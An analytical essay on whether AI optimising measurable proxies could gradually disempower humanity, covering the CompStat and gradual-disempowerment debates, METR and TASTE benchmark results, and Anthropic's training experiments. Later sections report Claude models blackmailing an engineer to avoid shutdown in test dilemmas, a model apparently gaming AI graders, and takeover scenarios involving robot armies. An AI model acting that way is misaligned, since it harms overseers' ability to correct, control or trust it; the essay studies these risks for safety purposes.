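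Clarke's evidence comes from two human institutions that pursue proxies. One is CompStat, the American police tracking system, which influences officers' pay and promotion. By Clarke's account, which relies on a podcast, cities at first became much safer. Then officers began to omit or misreport crimes, and to raise their activity figures by targeting people of the same race and age as known offenders. One year, reported crime in New York City was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40%. Clarke thought CompStat might have made cities less safe than they would otherwise have been, since departments had introduced other successful measures at the same time. He may be right, but a 40% fall is still large, and these figures don't show how much of it CompStat caused.

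Clarke thought "publish or perish", the pressure on academics to produce papers, was less harmful and perhaps beneficial overall. It lowers the value of some research, but important work continues, and there is no obviously better system. In both cases, people inside the institution still know what the proxy leaves out. Officers could tell interviewers about the missing crimes, and a scientist can recognize a worthless paper in a good journal. Clarke doubted that AI systems would have the common sense and the checks and balances that limit the damage in human institutions, so the two cases may make Part 1 look milder than it would be.

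Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's post, thought the final result would be far worse. A system built to reduce crime might begin by improving education and reducing lead pollution, but its goal gives it no reason to stop before rewiring people's brains to make them obey the law. A system built to predict the weather would be most accurate if the planet were frozen. Hobson argued that human survival is a very specific state of the world, and that averaging many crude goals will not produce it by accident. He allowed that the decline Clarke described might come first and last for decades. His argument assumes that the systems have almost unlimited power and push their goals to the extreme, which Clarke's two institutions could never do.

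Carl Shulman had also expected near-total loss if people could no longer undo the damage. He complained that Christiano's essay led readers to overlook that AI would end up controlling military force. He allowed that the outcome could stay mixed, for example if AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's robot army remained under human control.

Christiano replied that robot armies were not a short-term concern in Part 1, because developers could probably train systems to avoid actions that look bad on video, such as killing people. He usually imagined failures in which people had solved enough of the problem to prevent murder and sensor tampering for a long time, though not forever. But he agreed that a robot takeover would follow soon after people lost control, perhaps within about a year. He also said the most misleading sentence in Part 1 was its closing line about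 humanity spreading through the stars, which was the main support for Clarke's 1% world.

Clarke's later estimates were also more pessimistic. Clarke and Martin gave a very roughly 50% chance that the systems in Part 1 would leave some people alive, though mostly powerless. They reasoned that such a detailed sensory window would make extinction hard to hide. A short summary Clarke wrote later ends Part 1 with humanity either extinct or mostly disempowered. Nobody in these discussions had a way to calculate the odds, so the 50% is best read as an expression of uncertainty.

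A LessWrong post from 2024 took the opposite view, giving the two parts together less than a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Its author assumed that each AI system would be far too weak to take over alone and would run perhaps 1% of the world or less. The systems would have different goals, and companies would introduce them years apart. If one began using too much oxygen, public outcry, lawsuits and new rules would follow. The author therefore recommended ordinary regulation of how people use AI, like the EU's AI Act, and thought that neither alignment research nor a pause would help much with this danger.

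Commenters replied that humans nearly wiped out the chimpanzees without any plan or coordination, and that a public outcry works only while people still control the media and the government. The author conceded that the systems Christiano had in mind were more powerful than the post had assumed, and became less confident about setting an upper limit on the risk. The author still expected AI systems to check one another, so that an AI journalist would expose an AI chief executive. But no one knows how to train an AI journalist to care about the truth, and one trained to win readers would have the same problem as the chief executive.

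### Could it happen with aligned AI?

All of these estimates assume that the AI systems have the wrong goals. In the first footnote of the 2020 post, Clarke worried that Part 1 could happen even if researchers solved intent alignment, but left the idea for another time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed an argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*, though their concern is that institutions will stop depending on people, whereas Clarke had feared that people would come to depend on AI.

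Economies, governments and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well. People steer them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions' dependence on human labor and thought may matter more. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. Harmful ideologies have also had a limit, because a belief that destroys the communities holding it tends to disappear with them.

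AI could remove this dependence while doing exactly what its operators ask. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. A government that taxes AI companies and polices its cities with machines has less to lose by ignoring its residents. Ideas can spread from one AI system to another whether or not they benefit people.

The institutions might not keep one another in check. If the state taxed the AI companies to support everyone who had lost their job, for example, Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. People might also fail to notice the process or stop it, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on influencing laws and public opinion, and the early stages may feel like prosperity. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise while machines take over the first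 tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

The milder outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment* resembles Clarke's middle cases. People are rich but have little say in what the economy is for. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities, and human extinction becomes plausible.

One obvious objection is that people whose AI systems did what they wanted could ask those systems to help them keep their influence. The paper's answer is that people who hold back lose out to competitors who do not. This is the same collective action problem that Clarke describes, but the reason for permanence is different. A strike achieves nothing when nobody needs the workers, and a revolt is hard to win against an automated army, so people could lose the means of forcing a change even if no AI system ever tried to resist them. This possibility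 is missing from the argument that only power-seeking can lock in Part 1.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account treats technology as the force that drives history and people as bystanders. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people act on what they expect. Customers who expect their bank to fail withdraw their money, which may cause even a sound bank to fail. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could set off political movements and major conflict before the technology arrives, and these could redirect or reverse its spread. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

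Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and revolution, and explain how AI could weaken each of them, so the charge that they leave out opposition is too strong. But their explanation applies mainly after AI has replaced the workers and soldiers. Jedlička has a better point about timing, because people who see the change coming can act while employers and governments still need them. They might not succeed, though, and Jedlička's argument gives as much reason to expect a violent struggle as an orderly correction.

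## What have AI developments since 2020 shown?

Jedlička's hope that people will act early depends on their seeing the change coming. By late 2026, they had far more evidence than Clarke did in 2020. AI systems now do long stretches of professional work, so researchers can check the first steps of Clarke's argument directly. The last steps, in which society hands over control and cannot take it back, have not happened. The best evidence about these steps comes from AI companies, which already use AI to do and check much of their own work.

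### Is AI better at what can be measured?

If Clarke's first two steps are right, AI should improve fastest on tasks that are easy to score. This is because in reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and is trained to favor whatever scored well. A computer can easily score a program by running tests on it, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a line of research is worth starting, and it may take years to find out.

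METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress with a "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every four months on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

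Some of the new tasks called for judgment, and Newsroom America reports that models were weaker at these than at coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments, but did this less well than people.

The research group Epoch AI describes a similar pattern in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. It found progress speeding up on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress might not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. It did not see the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, even though software can grade those too. Checkable answers are therefore not enough by themselves to speed up progress. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not focused their training on that kind of test, though it had too little early data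 to reliably detect a change.

Benchmark scores may also overstate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's benchmark with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Errors in METR's measurements could hardly account for gaps this large. When the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between people, raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

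Naam concluded that influential forecasts of superintelligence are badly wrong. The gap between AI's benchmark results and its performance on company tasks is also roughly what one would expect from the first steps of Clarke's argument, because benchmark tasks come with a clear goal and a way to grade them, and tasks inside a company often have neither. But company tasks are messier in other ways that perfect grading wouldn't fix. An agent may have to work with old, undocumented code or guess what a colleague decided last week.

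### Can models judge research?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgment more directly, by asking whether models can tell a good AI safety research proposal from a weak one. A model from the AI company Anthropic wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only judgments the researchers were highly confident in, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, and Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would pick the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and almost all the models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing.

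Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks of autonomous tasks. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the results are weak evidence of which models have better judgment.

The test may also make models look worse than they are. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. When two proposals addressed the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the human judges had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that Fable had used very little computation and no web search. The commenter thought that neither the judges nor Fable had the resources to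 form a considered opinion.

People were rather bad at this too. Before they talked, the researchers' preferences matched one another's only an estimated 53% of the time. Clarke's argument starts from the claim that people already struggle with hard-to-measure goals, and *TASTE* supports that claim at least as well as the one about machines. The benchmark also uses a proxy, agreement with experts, because nobody knows which proposals would have led to useful research. A company that trained a model to do well on it would get a model good at picking proposals that experts like after ten minutes' reading.

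### Training for something nobody can score

Clarke's claim about machine learning applies only while intent alignment remains unsolved. Some work at Anthropic suggests that training can affect behaviour beyond what is scored. The company had found that its Claude models, and those of other companies, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour out.

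The researchers first trained the AI on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI always behaved well. Misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also had the AI explain its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data of the same kind to about 1%. They then tried conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice but never has to act itself. These worked just as well with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit of its behavior. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

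These results bear on the disagreement between Ngo and Christiano about whether systems trained on one kind of task will behave as intended on another. In these experiments they did so more than the researchers had expected, which slightly favors Ngo. But Christiano's alternative, a system that learns to please its judges, could have produced the same results. A commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained* similarly objected that nobody knows whether Claude learned the values or a proxy that correlated with them in training. The experiments also used older models, and newer ones might respond differently.

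### Do proxies come apart, and does anyone repair them?

*Sam Clarke's Shortform* gives “maximise positive feedback from your operator” as an example of a proxy that fails to capture what people want. OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra may be a mild case of a similar problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found the model very good at extremely hard problems but poor at working out what a user wanted. It seemed skilled at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, which might not match the user's intent. Researchers say a system is reward hacking when it scores well without doing the intended task. This is one commentator's opinion, and a model could misread requests for reasons unrelated to its graders.

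The response looks like the period of repair that Clarke's summary of Part 1 left out. Mowshowitz reported that most feedback on the model was negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with and said it would prioritize this. Users noticed the problem because they asked for one thing and got another, much as Dantzig noticed the bouillon, but they would have more trouble noticing a wrong answer that pleased them.

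To reduce blackmail, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas like those in the test used to measure it. The model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Kutasov and colleagues consider such fixes risky because they make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Clarke and Martin had expected that better measures in Part 1 would have much the same effect.

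One of Anthropic's own measures had also failed, a scoring model it uses as a stand-in for human preferences. When Kutasov and colleagues chose their training examples by its scores, the results were even worse than when they kept every example in which the AI had behaved well. They believe the scoring model, like Claude at the time, had not learned well what good behavior looked like in these situations.

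The company caught both problems, the first because it kept separate audits that it had not trained on. It used the flawed training on only two released models. So people can still repair a proxy when they own the system, have a second way of checking it, and can retrain it whenever they like. A city that buys its police software from a supplier may have none of these advantages.

### Competition, confusion and dependence

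Clarke expected competition to stop people from acting on problems they could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, suggests that competition can also stop outsiders from seeing them. METR had examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company had the right to remove confidential information before publication. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That may well be sincere, but competition still led Anthropic to withhold evidence about a risk. However, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say what kinds of evidence were missing, which is more than outsiders learn about most companies.

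Even with full access, METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If specialists looking at internal records cannot say whether AI has made research 1.3 times as fast or three times as fast, a voter has little chance of judging whether AI has made government worse. Clarke feared this kind of ambiguity for goals that are hard to measure, but it also seems to affect research speed, which sounds easier to measure.

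Dependency has started to appear in safety research. In the experiments on blackmail, Claude drafted the practice conversations, reviewed them, and rewrote the answers to fit its constitution. The misbehavior rate was about 1% with the full procedure, but 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewriting. Researchers could write such answers themselves, but far fewer of them. Baig and colleagues think people may need to automate safety research if automated AI development outruns their ability to manage the risks. People would then need AI to control AI, and the low scores on *TASTE* suggest that AI would be least reliable at deciding which safety problems deserve attention.

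None of this is lock-in, because Anthropic still employs people who could do the work more slowly. The blackmail tests come closer to showing how AI systems could make the loss permanent by opposing people, which is the only mechanism that could do so. In these tests, a model had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and in some cases being shut down would have prevented it from succeeding. Some models resisted, for the same reason Clarke gave for why a police system might prevent people from switching it off.

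But the cause seems to differ from those in Christiano's two stories. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, and concluded that a gap in the training was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had been ordinary chats without tools. When the model was given tools and placed in a dramatic story, it apparently fell back on what it had absorbed from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A gap in training is better news than a learned drive for influence, because developers can fill it once they know about it. The case also shows that a system may resist people for a reason neither Christiano nor Clarke had in mind, so looking only for bad proxies and influence-seeking would miss some of the danger.

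### Is there time for a slow failure?

Part 1 needs years to unfold, and Christiano had warned that fast enough progress would confine the same problems to a single laboratory. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects progress about that fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. This milestone is reached, roughly, when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Such a company would already depend on AI in Clarke's sense. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

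Less than three months earlier, the member of the group who expected such a researcher soonest had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic did most to change their minds. They used it to calculate that AI progress was already 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of reaching that speed by November 2026 had been less than 4%. Several simple ways of extending recent trends then gave arrival dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027.

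The group published quickly and warned of possible errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the overall conclusion. The 1.7 figure depends on an estimate with a wide range and on evidence that outsiders mostly cannot see. The February date also depends on "research taste", the ability to choose promising research. In a typical run of the adjusted model, AI matched the median human researcher at this by September 2026. On *TASTE*, the best model was 17 points behind the estimate for human researchers. The benchmark covers only safety proposals and may underestimate the models, but the gap is a reason to prefer the later dates.

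Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align such a system. If their forecast is right, society will not spend decades becoming dependent on AI. People would still know how to run their institutions without it, which would remove one obstacle to changing course. But there might be only months to fix problems, and the work would happen inside a few companies, where the proxies are benchmark scores and graders' ratings that few outsiders can check.

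Naam's figures suggest slower progress. OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If work outside the AI companies is at least as messy as work inside them, police departments and legislatures will hand over their hardest decisions even later, and people will have years to find out what the systems do badly. In the meantime, the systems would take over the work that is easiest to score, so the kind of slow failure Clarke described would still have time to develop.
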